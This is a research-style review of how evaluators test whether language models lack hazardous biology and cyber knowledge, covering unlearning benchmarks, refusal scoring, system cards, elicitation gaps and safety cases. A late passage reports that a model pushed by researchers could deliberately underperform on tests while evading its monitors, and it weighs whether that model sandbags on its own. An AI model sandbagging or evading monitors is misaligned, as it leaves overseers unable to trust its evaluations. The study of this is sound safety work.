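They also tested the OLMo model on 50 open questions. After unlearning, the model gave the right answers a lower probability, which suggests that the effect was not limited to the formats in the table. But this is a form of text scoring, and the researchers did not grade what the model wrote.

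### When the test supplies the answers

Researchers have often recovered much of an unlearned model's lost accuracy with adversarial prompts or a little further training. The recovered accuracy could come from knowledge that survived unlearning or from the test itself. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that such tests can put information into the model, a problem they call information injection.

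One of their examples is a prefix, a string of 100 tokens placed before each question, which earlier researchers had optimised automatically to bring out right answers. With it, an unlearned model scored nearly 55% on the WMDP biology questions. Feng and colleagues estimated how much information it would take to specify that many answers and how much the prefix could hold:

needed: 1,300 questions × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

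available: 100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The prefix could therefore hold roughly enough information to supply the answers itself, though this does not show that it did. The earlier researchers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so it could not have encoded the other answers individually, but it could have encoded a pattern that the questions share. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on this benchmark, so a prefix that pushed the model towards long options could explain much of the increase without any knowledge of biology.

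Feng and colleagues tested the idea by training a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the benchmark until it had memorised the questions. They optimised a prefix on this copy using seven questions, then gave the prefix to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix can inject knowledge. But it may also have helped a very small model handle option letters, or brought out biology that the model already knew, so the experiment doesn't show where the right answers came from.

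Further training can mislead testers in a similar way. TOFU, a common unlearning benchmark, consists of questions about 200 invented authors. The small model Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so its training data could not have included anything about them. Yet after Feng and colleagues trained it on some of the questions, it did significantly better on unseen questions about different authors. The questions evidently share patterns that a model can learn. If an unlearned model improved in this way, a tester could mistake the improvement for recovered knowledge.

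### One model, several verdicts

The effect of the optimised prefix also depended on how Feng and colleagues scored the model's answers. With the prefix, the unlearned model scored 53.9% on the biology questions under letter scoring, but 26.3% when they let it write freely and judged the text. They describe the second result as little improvement and conclude that letter scoring may overstate how much the model still knows.

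The gap is probably smaller than it looks. A score of 53.9% with four options, corrected for guessing, means the model knew about 38.5% of the answers. The 26.3% score for written answers would need little correction if the model did not see the options, because it was unlikely to guess the right text. That low score could also mean that unlearning damaged the model's writing, and that it still had knowledge only letter scoring could detect.

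Feng and colleagues saw a similar split after further training. Unlearned models tended to return to the original model's accuracy under letter scoring but not under text scoring, and the difference was especially clear for NPO. A tester would therefore conclude from letter scoring that the knowledge had come back, but from text scoring that most of it was still missing.

They also compared RMU and NPO on three answer tasks, using the first 100 questions from each part of WMDP. In each task, they measured how often adding a short string was enough to produce the right answer. The table shows how the success rates on biology changed relative to the original model.

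| What counts as a right answer | RMU | NPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right letter is more probable than the other three | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| The right letter is more probable than any other token | Much lower | Much lower |
| The model writes the text of the right answer | Lower | Higher |

The models often still gave the right letter a higher probability than the other three, but some other token had become more probable than any of the four. A tester who checked only whether the models wrote the right letter would record this as forgetting. When the models had to write the answer text, NPO appeared to have increased their knowledge.

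Even the results for written answers depend on the measure. Feng and colleagues also divided the length of each answer by the length of the shortest added string that produced it, so a higher ratio means the answer was easier to bring out. The median ratio for biology was 2.5 for the original model, 1.58 for NPO and 1.25 for RMU. By this measure, NPO made the answers harder to bring out, even though it raised the success rate.

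Neither method targeted the chemistry questions, so these served as a check for general damage. On the two tasks that used letters, RMU's chemistry results stayed close to the original model's, while NPO's fell. Some of NPO's apparent forgetting in biology may therefore be general damage rather than a loss of biology knowledge.

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a "cross-format leakage matrix", a table showing how much of the material targeted for unlearning a model still produces in each test format. If a model can still produce the material in one format, low scores in the others do not show that it has forgotten it. The table would be easier to interpret if it also included harmless questions on a neighbouring subject. If the model fails those too in a given format, a low score on the targeted material in that format is weak evidence of forgetting.

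### Repeated sampling

Many unlearning tests use greedy decoding and take one answer per question. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, ICML 2026) instead measures how likely forgotten knowledge is to reappear when a model produces k samples. On TOFU, WMDP and MUSE (a benchmark built on books and news articles), almost all existing methods seemed to work under greedy decoding but leaked information under ordinary sampling.

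This matters because people normally use chat models with sampling and can ask the same question many times. But some leaked answers may be lucky guesses, so a leak is only convincing if a model that never learned the material produces the answer less often. TOFU suits this comparison because a model cannot know invented authors without training on them. Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose an unlearning method designed to withstand repeated sampling, and report that a model treated with it leaked nothing on TOFU over many samples.

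### Evidence that knowledge survives

Some of the earliest evidence came from changing the test format. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Lynch and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model did well on its developers' test of forgetting, but it answered Harry Potter trivia questions about as well as the original model.

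Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), addressed information injection more directly. They retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. This recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. The design makes injection an unlikely explanation, although the TOFU result shows that it is hard to be sure two groups of questions share no useful patterns.

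Training on unrelated material is even less likely to teach a model the answers. After Fan and colleagues trained the NPO version of Qwen2.5-14B on school maths problems, its WMDP score rose from 36% to 60%. Maths problems contain no hazardous biology, so the model must have kept much of it. The RMU version stayed at 32%, but this does not prove that RMU had removed the knowledge. Training on the subject it was meant to forget raised its score to 79%, ten points higher than the NPO version's after the same training, though that training could have taught it some of the answers again.

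Compression avoids the problem because storing parameters with fewer bits adds no information about any subject. NPO had lowered a model's score for knowledge of the forgotten books in MUSE to 2.1. The score rose to 30.3 when Fan and colleagues compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter, which is strong evidence that the model still encoded some of the material. The effect did not appear on WMDP, where the NPO model scored 28% before and after compression. MUSE first trains the model on the books it is meant to forget, and such recently learned material may behave differently from knowledge from the model's original training.

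### When worked examples change nothing

Some attempts to bring knowledge back fail. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) tested whether placing worked examples before the WMDP biology questions would help unlearned models answer them. They also wrote 100 harmless questions on neighbouring subjects at a similar level. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr answered correctly, with worked examples taken from the harmless set.

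| Version | WMDP, no examples | WMDP, with examples | Harmless, no examples | Harmless, with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 65.9 | 64.2 | 98 | 99 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 24.4 | 47 | 25 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 24.7 | 26 | 25 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 26.8 | 67 | 25 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 26.6 | 36 | 25 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 47.1 | 28 | 93 |

For four of the five methods, the examples did not bring back any knowledge of the hazardous questions. But the same four versions also scored exactly 25% on the harmless questions when they saw the examples. Without examples, the version trained with SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, had answered 67% of the harmless questions correctly. The examples cannot have erased that knowledge, so they must have disrupted the way the model answers. The WMDP scores alone therefore don't show that these methods removed the hazardous knowledge.

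The models may have chosen the same letter every time. This would give 25% on 100 questions if the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. It would also explain why several methods had identical WMDP scores in this test. If so, the scores don't measure what the models know. A positive control that used only the original model would have missed the problem, because that model did well with the same examples. Detecting it required asking the unlearned models harmless questions.

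The result was different for ELM, which trains the model to respond like a novice on the chosen subject. With the harmless examples, the model's score rose by 20 points on the hazardous questions and from 28% to 93% on the harmless ones. Examples from school and college biology raised the WMDP score further, to 55.8%, not far below the original model's. These examples are unlikely to contain the answers to the hazardous questions, so ELM had probably hidden much of the knowledge without removing it. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3 8B, where the same kind of examples raised the ELM version's score only from 33% to 39%.

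### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

A model that was never trained on the material to be forgotten may still infer some of the answers, so a low score is not always the right goal for unlearning. Researchers can measure how many answers can be inferred by training a reference model in the same way but without that material.

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, tested unlearning in models that answer questions about images. They trained each model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks MMBench or ScienceQA, then had it unlearn 100 of them. For comparison, they trained a reference model on only the other 900. In the main experiments, the reference models still got 77% to 82% of the 100 questions right, compared with 95% to 100% for the original models. An unlearned model that scored 25% would therefore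 have lost far more than it had learned from those 100 questions.

The researchers measured how far each unlearned model was from its reference with

D = |F − F*| + |R − R*|

where F and R are its accuracy on the forgotten and retained questions, and F* and R* are the reference model's. Of the 170 unlearned models that kept at least 70% accuracy on the retained questions, 132 were closer to the reference than the original model was. Yet in their hidden states, 159 of the 170 were farther from it. This does not prove that knowledge survived, because a large change to a model can move its hidden states away from the reference even if it removes the facts. It does show that a model can match the reference's scores without closely resembling it inside.

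To look for hidden knowledge, Khan and colleagues reordered the options in the forgotten questions that a model got wrong, then counted how many of these questions it got right in every new order. The first five rows of the table come from the main experiments. For the last two rows, the researchers had trained the original and reference models on several option orders from the start.

| Model and benchmark | Unlearned models | Reference model |
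| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA, MMBench | 13% | 26% |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 23% | 17% |
| BakLLaVA, MMBench | 16% | 10% |
| BakLLaVA, ScienceQA | 26% | 26% |
| Qwen, MMBench | 4% | 0% |
| LLaVA with varied orders, MMBench | 9% | 7% |
| LLaVA with varied orders, ScienceQA | 25% | 6% |

In the main experiments, the unlearned models recovered about as many answers as the reference models, so Khan and colleagues found no sign of hidden knowledge. But most of these models had learned little that could be hidden. In LLaVA and BakLLaVA, the original model led the reference by 18 to 21 points on the forgotten questions, but by only 5 to 11 points when the options were in a different order. These models had mostly memorised particular questions with their options in a particular order.

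Training on several orders made the models learn more of the content, and they kept their lead when tested on a new order. On ScienceQA, the unlearned models recovered 25% of the answers they had got wrong, while the reference model recovered 6%. Khan and colleagues conclude that unlearning had suppressed the answer in its original format without removing the knowledge.

The comparison on ScienceQA is less certain than it looks. The reference model got only 18 of the 100 forgotten questions wrong, so its 6% is a single question. Those 18 were also probably the hardest to answer without training on them. The unlearned models got many easier questions wrong too, and may have used general knowledge to answer some of these correctly in a new order. Comparing the models on the same questions would remove this difference in difficulty.

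The way an evaluator scores written answers can also distort the result. One NPO model scored 67% on the forgotten MMBench questions when its most probable letter was counted as its answer. It scored 90% under a lenient rule that accepted any reply containing the right letter, because its replies often listed several letters. Khan and colleagues found another problem with the lenient rule when they used it to check replies for a deliberately wrong letter. When the prompt left out the options, an untrained model scored 87% for the right letters and 84% for the wrong ones, so the test barely distinguished right letters from wrong ones.

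Reference models like these require only a little extra training on top of an existing model, but knowledge added this way may be easier to remove than knowledge from the original training. Retraining a large model from scratch for every unlearning test would cost too much. For hazardous biology, the closest existing equivalent to such a retrained model is the set of filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues. Researchers could apply NPO, RMU and refusal training to the matching unfiltered model and compare the results with the filtered models in each format.

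## How do developers test for dangerous knowledge, and in which formats?

Before releasing a large model, a company tests it, compares the results with thresholds it has set, and publishes the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. The company's safety framework, a policy for managing catastrophic risks, links each threshold to safeguards. Companies rarely have a copy of the model trained without hazardous material, so they usually cannot make the comparison that the filtered models allow.

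OpenAI calls its two main thresholds High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm with a known pathogen. Critical covers help for experts working on a new pathogen. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

### What current system cards test

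The table summarises the main biology and cyber tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Subject | Task | Conditions | Comparison | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, High | Multiple-choice questions and short written answers about laboratory problems | Refusals scored both as failures and as successes | Human experts | Below the threshold on one test, above it on another, and dependent on refusals on a third |
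| Biology, Critical | Predicting experimental results, most of them unpublished | Software tools in some tests, and a version without refusals | Thresholds set with experts' advice | "scored below this threshold" |
| Cyber, known flaws | Writing programs that exploit the flaws | Debugging tools, five attempts per flaw on one benchmark | The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol | Full marks on that benchmark |
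| Cyber, unknown flaws | Breaking into a browser and an operating system | Web access and up to 64 helper agents | None | "meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold" |

OpenAI already applies its High safeguards in biology, so it now claims only that its models lack Critical capability there. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats that model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. It therefore concentrates on whether the model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Questions about textbook knowledge can hardly change either company's decisions about such capable models, but they still matter for weaker models and for models whose developers used filtering or unlearning to limit dangerous knowledge.

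Developers often stop short of a firm conclusion. In 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice cause severe harm. That year, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave a dangerous level of help with biological weapons (*System card*, 2025), and released the model with stronger safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* used the words "cannot rule out" for Astra's cyber abilities, a month before Astra's system card placed the model at Critical.

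"Cannot rule out" means that the tests did not show that the model lacks an ability, so the developer acts as if the model has it without claiming that it does. "Scored below this threshold" describes a test result, and OpenAI calls its biology thresholds indicative and several of the Critical ones preliminary.

### How to score a refusal

One of the biology tests has 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with four options each. Astra's published scores correspond to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 questions that it refused or did not fully answer. The result depends heavily on how the tester scores those 16.

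| Treatment of the 16 questions | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as wrong | 38/60 | 63% |
| Leave them out | 38/44 | 86% |
| Count them as right | 54/60 | 90% |

The threshold is 80%, based on the experts' most common answers. Astra scores 63% if refusals count as failures and 90% if the refused questions are left out, and OpenAI publishes both figures. Leaving the questions out assumes that the model would do as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful because it probably refused the most hazardous ones. If Astra knew none of the 16 answers but guessed, it would get about four right and score 70%. If it knew all of them, it would score 90%, so the test doesn't show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

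Testers can avoid this problem by using a version of the model that its developer has trained not to refuse, often called a helpful-only model. OpenAI did so for its Critical biology tests. In one, the model had to predict how mutations affect SHP2, a well-studied human protein. The ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. The threshold was 0.60, and a perfect score would be 1. On two other tests, the helpful-only version did slightly better. Training a model not to refuse evidently changes it in other ways too, so it makes sense to test both versions and use the better score.

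The non-profit SecureBio tested four variants of a newer model with different safeguards on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives scores between about 59% and 62%, leaving out refused questions. The safeguards seem to have had little effect on the model's accuracy when it answered.

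Biological safeguards had a large effect on whether the model answered. On one hazardous multi-step task, an early variant with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off refused only 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. A tester who counted refusals as failures would have recorded a complete loss of ability within two weeks, although a variant without any biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the same task.

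Some developers release more than one version of the same model. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model without some of Fable's safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Fable's additional safeguards block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so someone who could test only Fable might mistake a blocked task for a lack of ability. The successors are Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms the earlier Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card.

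Outside testers may get no reply from the model, not even a refusal, because the provider's software drops their request. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 commercial models and counted these dropped requests separately, since testers cannot learn from them what a model knows. For some models, the software dropped up to 78.6% of requests.

### From lettered options to written answers

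The research organisation FutureHouse wrote ProtocolQA as a multiple-choice biology test about errors in published laboratory procedures. OpenAI took 108 of its questions, removed the options and asked for short written answers, which it considered harder and more realistic. Written answers are closer to laboratory work because a scientist whose experiment has failed has no list of four possible mistakes to choose from.

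The change also required a new human comparison. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience answered the written questions, and OpenAI set the threshold at 54%, the 80th-percentile expert score. If it had kept a threshold from the multiple-choice version, the model could have scored lower against it only because the written format was harder.

Astra scored 41.4% on the written questions, or 45.4% with refusals counted as successes, both below the threshold. But it exceeded the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench, another test with written answers. For that test, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used, altering several steps if a procedure came from a publication, and wrote three questions about errors in each. The threshold was 36.4%, the 80th percentile score among 12 experts. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% with refusals counted as successes.

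Astra beat the experts on TroubleshootingBench but not on ProtocolQA, even though TroubleshootingBench covers unpublished, hands-on knowledge, which might be expected to make it harder for a model that learns from text. The tests used different experts and different questions, and either could explain the reversal. Citing only the ProtocolQA result as evidence that Astra troubleshoots worse than experts would omit contrary evidence from a test in the same format.

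The Virology Capabilities Test keeps its options but makes guessing much harder. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it marks every true statement and no false one. Someone who guesses independently on n statements is right with probability

1/2ⁿ

Random guessing gets a question with five statements fully right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary four-option question. The format also lowers the scores of people and models that know most of the material. A test-taker who judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time gets the whole question right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), if the errors are independent. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than it would be on ordinary multiple choice, unless the tester compares it with experts' scores. Experts averaged 21.6%, far below GPT-6.2 Astra's score.

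SecureBio has also made a second version of the test that is more resistant to shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on the new one. Scores on WMDP-Bio fell when researchers removed its shortcut questions, so the Astra models' similar scores on both versions are some evidence that they were not relying on the cues SecureBio removed.

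Developers still use both formats. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a model that assists life-science research, lists the written version of ProtocolQA and a virology test in which several options can be right.

### From questions to tasks

Strong models now score so high on many question sets that the sets no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI is considering retiring both TroubleshootingBench and the 60-question test, and has already retired two cyber benchmarks for this reason. Models may also have seen the answers during training. On ExploitBench, which allows five attempts per flaw, Astra once failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but took control using a different one it recalled, so it passed without solving the problem in the test. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after Astra's training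 data ended.

The newest biology tests ask about unpublished experiments, so a model cannot have memorised the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for High from those for Critical, and Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes several new ones. One of these, Bio-Probe, draws on 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. With so few results, the 95% margin of error could be as large as 21 percentage points if a tester measured the share of correct predictions.

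Tasks like these can also contain shortcuts. In an earlier test, OpenAI gave models five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. The test was supposed to hide the fact that only one candidate was right, but some versions of the model inferred it from a setting in the test environment with "single_true" in its name. OpenAI retired the test.

Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0% on that protein test. Ignorance alone does not easily explain these scores, because naming one candidate at random would give the right answer about 20% of the time. Perhaps Astra named several candidates or none. The threshold was 30%, and a reader told only that Astra scored below it would not know that there might have been a problem with the format.

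Time and equipment matter more in such tasks than in answering questions. When OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, they supervised it but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to succeed against a version that turned out to lack some protections, so a test that ended after a day would have recorded a failure. It took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

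The security company Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its targets may have been harder than OpenAI's, so the results do not contradict each other. But someone who saw only Irregular's results might have concluded that Astra could not attack well-protected software. Irregular also found that Astra solved nine of ten long tasks at least once, while its average success rate across attempts was 59%. A tester who allowed one attempt per task would probably have seen it fail several of those nine.

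### Knowing facts and helping someone act on them

Tests for dangerous knowledge measure only part of what a developer needs to find out. For example, a model may know that bread needs yeast and a warm kitchen but be unable to work out from a baker's description why a loaf came out flat. A model that lacks a fact may still be useful because it can look the fact up.

Jin and colleagues separately measure how well each model answers four-option questions about hazardous chemistry and biology, how well it resists repeated attempts to obtain harmful content, and how usable that content is when it complies. Across the 12 models, the correlations between these measures were weak to moderate, from 0.33 to 0.56. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in how well they resisted, and models that resisted well did not give less usable answers when they complied. The correlations are imprecise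 with only 12 models, but they do not justify using one measure in place of another.

Jin and colleagues treat the multiple-choice score as an upper bound on what a model can recall without options. This is usually reasonable for large models, but a model that developers have altered can recall more than its multiple-choice score suggests, even when that score is low. For example, the NPO version of Qwen2.5-14B gave correct written answers 28% of the time, while its multiple-choice score was about 15% after correcting for guessing.

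Written answers also need a grader, and the grader may be wrong. In the same study, a language model graded the models' resistance and the usability of their answers. It ranked the answers in much the same order as three human experts, but its scores were 23.8 points higher for resistance and 18.4 points higher for usability on a 100-point scale. A developer that set a threshold using human grades but graded a new model automatically could reach the wrong verdict even if the model's answers were the same.

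Trials with human participants measure help more directly. Some participants work on a task with the model and others without it, usually with ordinary internet access. The difference in success between the groups is called uplift:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 included trials of this kind, as well as question sets and probing by experts. The results of a trial depend on whether people know what to ask, whether they can follow the answers, and what they could have found without the model. Comparing a model's benchmark score with an expert's score doesn't measure any of these factors.

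Trials are expensive, and small ones are poor evidence that a model provides no help. Suppose 8 of 20 people succeed with the model and 5 of 20 without it (invented numbers). The uplift is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −14 to +44. A developer could truthfully report no statistically significant uplift, even though the trial had not ruled out that the model more than doubles the success rate. For safety, participants also have to work on a harmless substitute or stop at a written plan, so someone must judge how well success on these tasks predicts success at the real one.

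### What safety frameworks promise

In their safety frameworks, developers generally promise to test more than a model's everyday performance. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework describes tests meant to approximate the full ability an adversary could draw out of a model, using the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to testing models without safety training and to considering the resources a realistic attacker would have.

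Astra's High-level biology tests used a weaker procedure, which adjusted the scores instead of testing a version of the model without refusals. This made little difference because Astra already had High safeguards. It would matter much more if a developer wanted to show that a model did not need those safeguards, as the 60-question test illustrates.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting and justifying thresholds, was 17%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion in this area would have scored only 39%, the lowest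 such figure of the four areas they assessed.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without that definition, outsiders cannot judge how certain a developer needs to be that a model lacks an ability before releasing it. Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, not what companies do in practice, so the low scores do not show that the companies test badly. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But the commitments now have legal weight in California, where the law SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

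### The elicitation gap

Even a careful developer may not draw out everything a model can do. The difference between what an evaluator obtained and what someone else could obtain is called the elicitation gap. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, has pointed out that models often fail without tools or supporting software but succeed with them. The evaluation organisation METR found that, on some tasks, such changes in testing made a larger difference than moving to a newer model.

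Many published claims about what AI cannot do omit this information. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. They compared the tested models with the best model publicly available at the time, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The gap in the median paper was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

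The 10.45-point figure probably overstates the gap at the time of testing, because most papers do not report when the models were tested and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and whose models had an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The work in those papers may also have been more careful in other ways, so the typical gap could be between the two figures.

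The findings about reporting do not depend on these estimates. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of testing. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Yet about 52.5% of abstracts, after a correction for classification errors, stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. With reasoning on, a model can recall many facts that it otherwise fails to recall. If a paper reports a gap in a model's knowledge without saying whether reasoning was on, readers cannot tell whether the gap would remain with it on.

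Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how small losses could accumulate. If a test falls short in nine independent ways and each leaves 90% of the model's ability intact, 39% remains (0.9⁹). In practice, these factors are not independent, and a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. The researchers did not repeat any of the tests, so they do not know how many published conclusions would change with a better model or better methods.

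All of this supports treating a developer's result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer has a few weeks for testing. SecureBio, for example, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. But users have months or years with the released model and can improve their prompts and software. If the model's weights are public, they can also train it further.

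But a lower bound alone cannot justify a release. If a developer may always have missed something, no result could ever show that a model is safe enough, and every model would need the strictest safeguards. Those have costs of their own, such as refusing legitimate researchers. What the decision requires is an estimate of how much the test could have missed. If S is the measured score, T the threshold and G the elicitation gap, the model stays below the threshold only if

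G < T − S

With refusals counted as successes, Astra scores 45.4 on ProtocolQA against a threshold of 54, so T − S is 8.6 points. The claim that Astra is below the threshold therefore assumes that G, the gain from better prompts, tools or further training, is less than 8.6 points. A developer can test this assumption by trying to raise the score, and can set the threshold lower to leave a safety margin, as Stelling and colleagues recommend. If it cannot estimate G, it can apply the safeguards as a precaution, as OpenAI did with its ChatGPT agent. The developer then does not need to make an absence claim, but it does need adequate safeguards.

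Concluding from a model's behaviour that it lacks knowledge also assumes that it is not deliberately holding back. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without them noticing. This does not show that Astra has done so on its own initiative, but it means that if the monitors detect nothing, that is weak evidence that it has not.

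GPT-6.2 Astra gives some reason to consider deliberate underperformance, since it showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and scored slightly lower on OpenAI's High-level biology tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions this worry, though more as a general concern than because of these scores. SecureBio's results make a broad attempt to appear ignorant less likely, since the model scored about three points higher than its predecessor on both versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. However, it did worse on two other biology question sets, and the scores alone cannot show whether it knew less or tried less hard.

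## What must be tested and reported before calling knowledge absent?

"The model doesn't know this" can mean at least four things. In the table below, each claim is stronger than the one above it and needs more evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model failed in this format | A score, with the wording, the settings and the number of attempts | Every other format |
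| The model failed in every format tested | The same questions in each format, and controls showing that each format can detect the knowledge | Better prompts, more attempts, further training |
| The model stays ignorant under a stated budget of prompting, sampling and fine-tuning | A serious attempt to bring the knowledge out, and evidence that the same attempt works on models that hide knowledge | People with a larger budget or newer methods |
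| The model has not encoded the knowledge | A record of the training data, or a close match to a model that never saw the material, in hidden states as well as answers | Documents that a search of the data missed |

A paper that reports one score supports only the claim in the top row, however it words its conclusion. Gringras and Salahshoor likewise argue that any capability claim reported without its test settings describes only one test configuration.

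Developers deciding whether to release a model need the claim about a stated budget, because users will keep trying to draw out the knowledge after the tests end. The budget depends on users' access to the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the tester also has to try fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). If users can only send prompts to the developer's servers, prompting and sampling may be enough, unless someone could steal the weights.

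Whether a model has encoded a fact matters less in deciding whether to release the model, because a fact that nobody can extract does no harm, and a model that never stored the fact may still infer it or look it up. Encoding matters more when the goal is deletion. Feng and colleagues mention the legal right to have personal data erased as one motive for unlearning.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, show how an absence claim can fit into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In their inability argument, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists ways to cause harm with an unrestricted model and designs safer proxy tasks. The developer then has to show five things:

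- A model that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out the harmful plans.
- The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability if the model has it.
- The model will not gain the ability while it is in use.
- The red team is good enough at finding plans compared with real attackers.

A developer that is 95% sure of each point can be only 77% sure of all five if the errors are independent (0.95⁵).

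### Controls and the failures they prevent

A tester who tries several formats but reports only one can choose the result. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) warns that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to pick tasks that a model does badly on, and evaluators could pick formats the same way. The tester should therefore write down the questions, formats and pass rules before the test, a kind of pre-registration that *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes for AI evaluations. Prompts still need some tuning, and METR's example guidelines for bringing out a model's abilities (2024) have testers do this on a separate set of practice tasks.

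Researchers should use the same questions in every format. Otherwise a gap between two scores may come from the different questions, as it may have in the comparison of letter and text scoring on filtered models.

The test also needs two comparison models, a positive control and a model that never saw the material. For an unlearned model, these could be the original model and a filtered one. If P is the positive control's score, N the score of the model that never saw the material, and T the score of the model under test, then

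retained share = (T − N)/(P − N)

This follows from the earlier equation for accuracy, A = s × p + g × (1 − p). If s and g (the chances of scoring on known and unknown answers) are the same for all three models, subtracting N cancels the standalone g, and the division cancels the factor s − g. The result is the tested model's share of the knowledge that separates the two comparison models.

A score near the floor also means little when the positive control scores near the floor too. In the formula, P − N is then close to zero, so a small random error in T greatly changes the retained share. If P − N is 4 points instead of 40, a tester would need about 100 times as many questions to estimate the retained share with the same precision.

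Many testers don't have a model trained without the material to use as a baseline. For multiple-choice tests, they can at least use the tested model's score when it is given only the answer options, though this doesn't account for answers the model could infer from the question.

Refusals and unreadable answers should be counted separately from wrong answers, because neither shows that the model lacks the knowledge. METR classes refusals and formatting errors as spurious failures, which a little training or a bug fix can remove. It tells testers to either fix them and rerun the task or count the task as a success. It classes a lack of domain knowledge as a real failure. Only real failures support a claim that knowledge is absent, so testers have to read the failed answers and record why each one failed.

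The formula fails if unlearning has damaged the tested model's ability to answer, because its s is then lower than the other models'. Harmless questions on a related subject can reveal this damage, as they did for several unlearned versions of Zephyr.

### A worked report

Suppose a developer has trained a model to forget beekeeping. A tester writes 400 questions and puts each one in four formats. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and all the numbers are invented.

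| Format | Original model | Model that never saw beekeeping texts | Unlearned model | Refused or unreadable, unlearned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat question | 66 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| Raw completion | 58 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Letter scoring | 76 | 34 | 36 | 0 |
| Text scoring | 31 | 27 | 26 | 0 |

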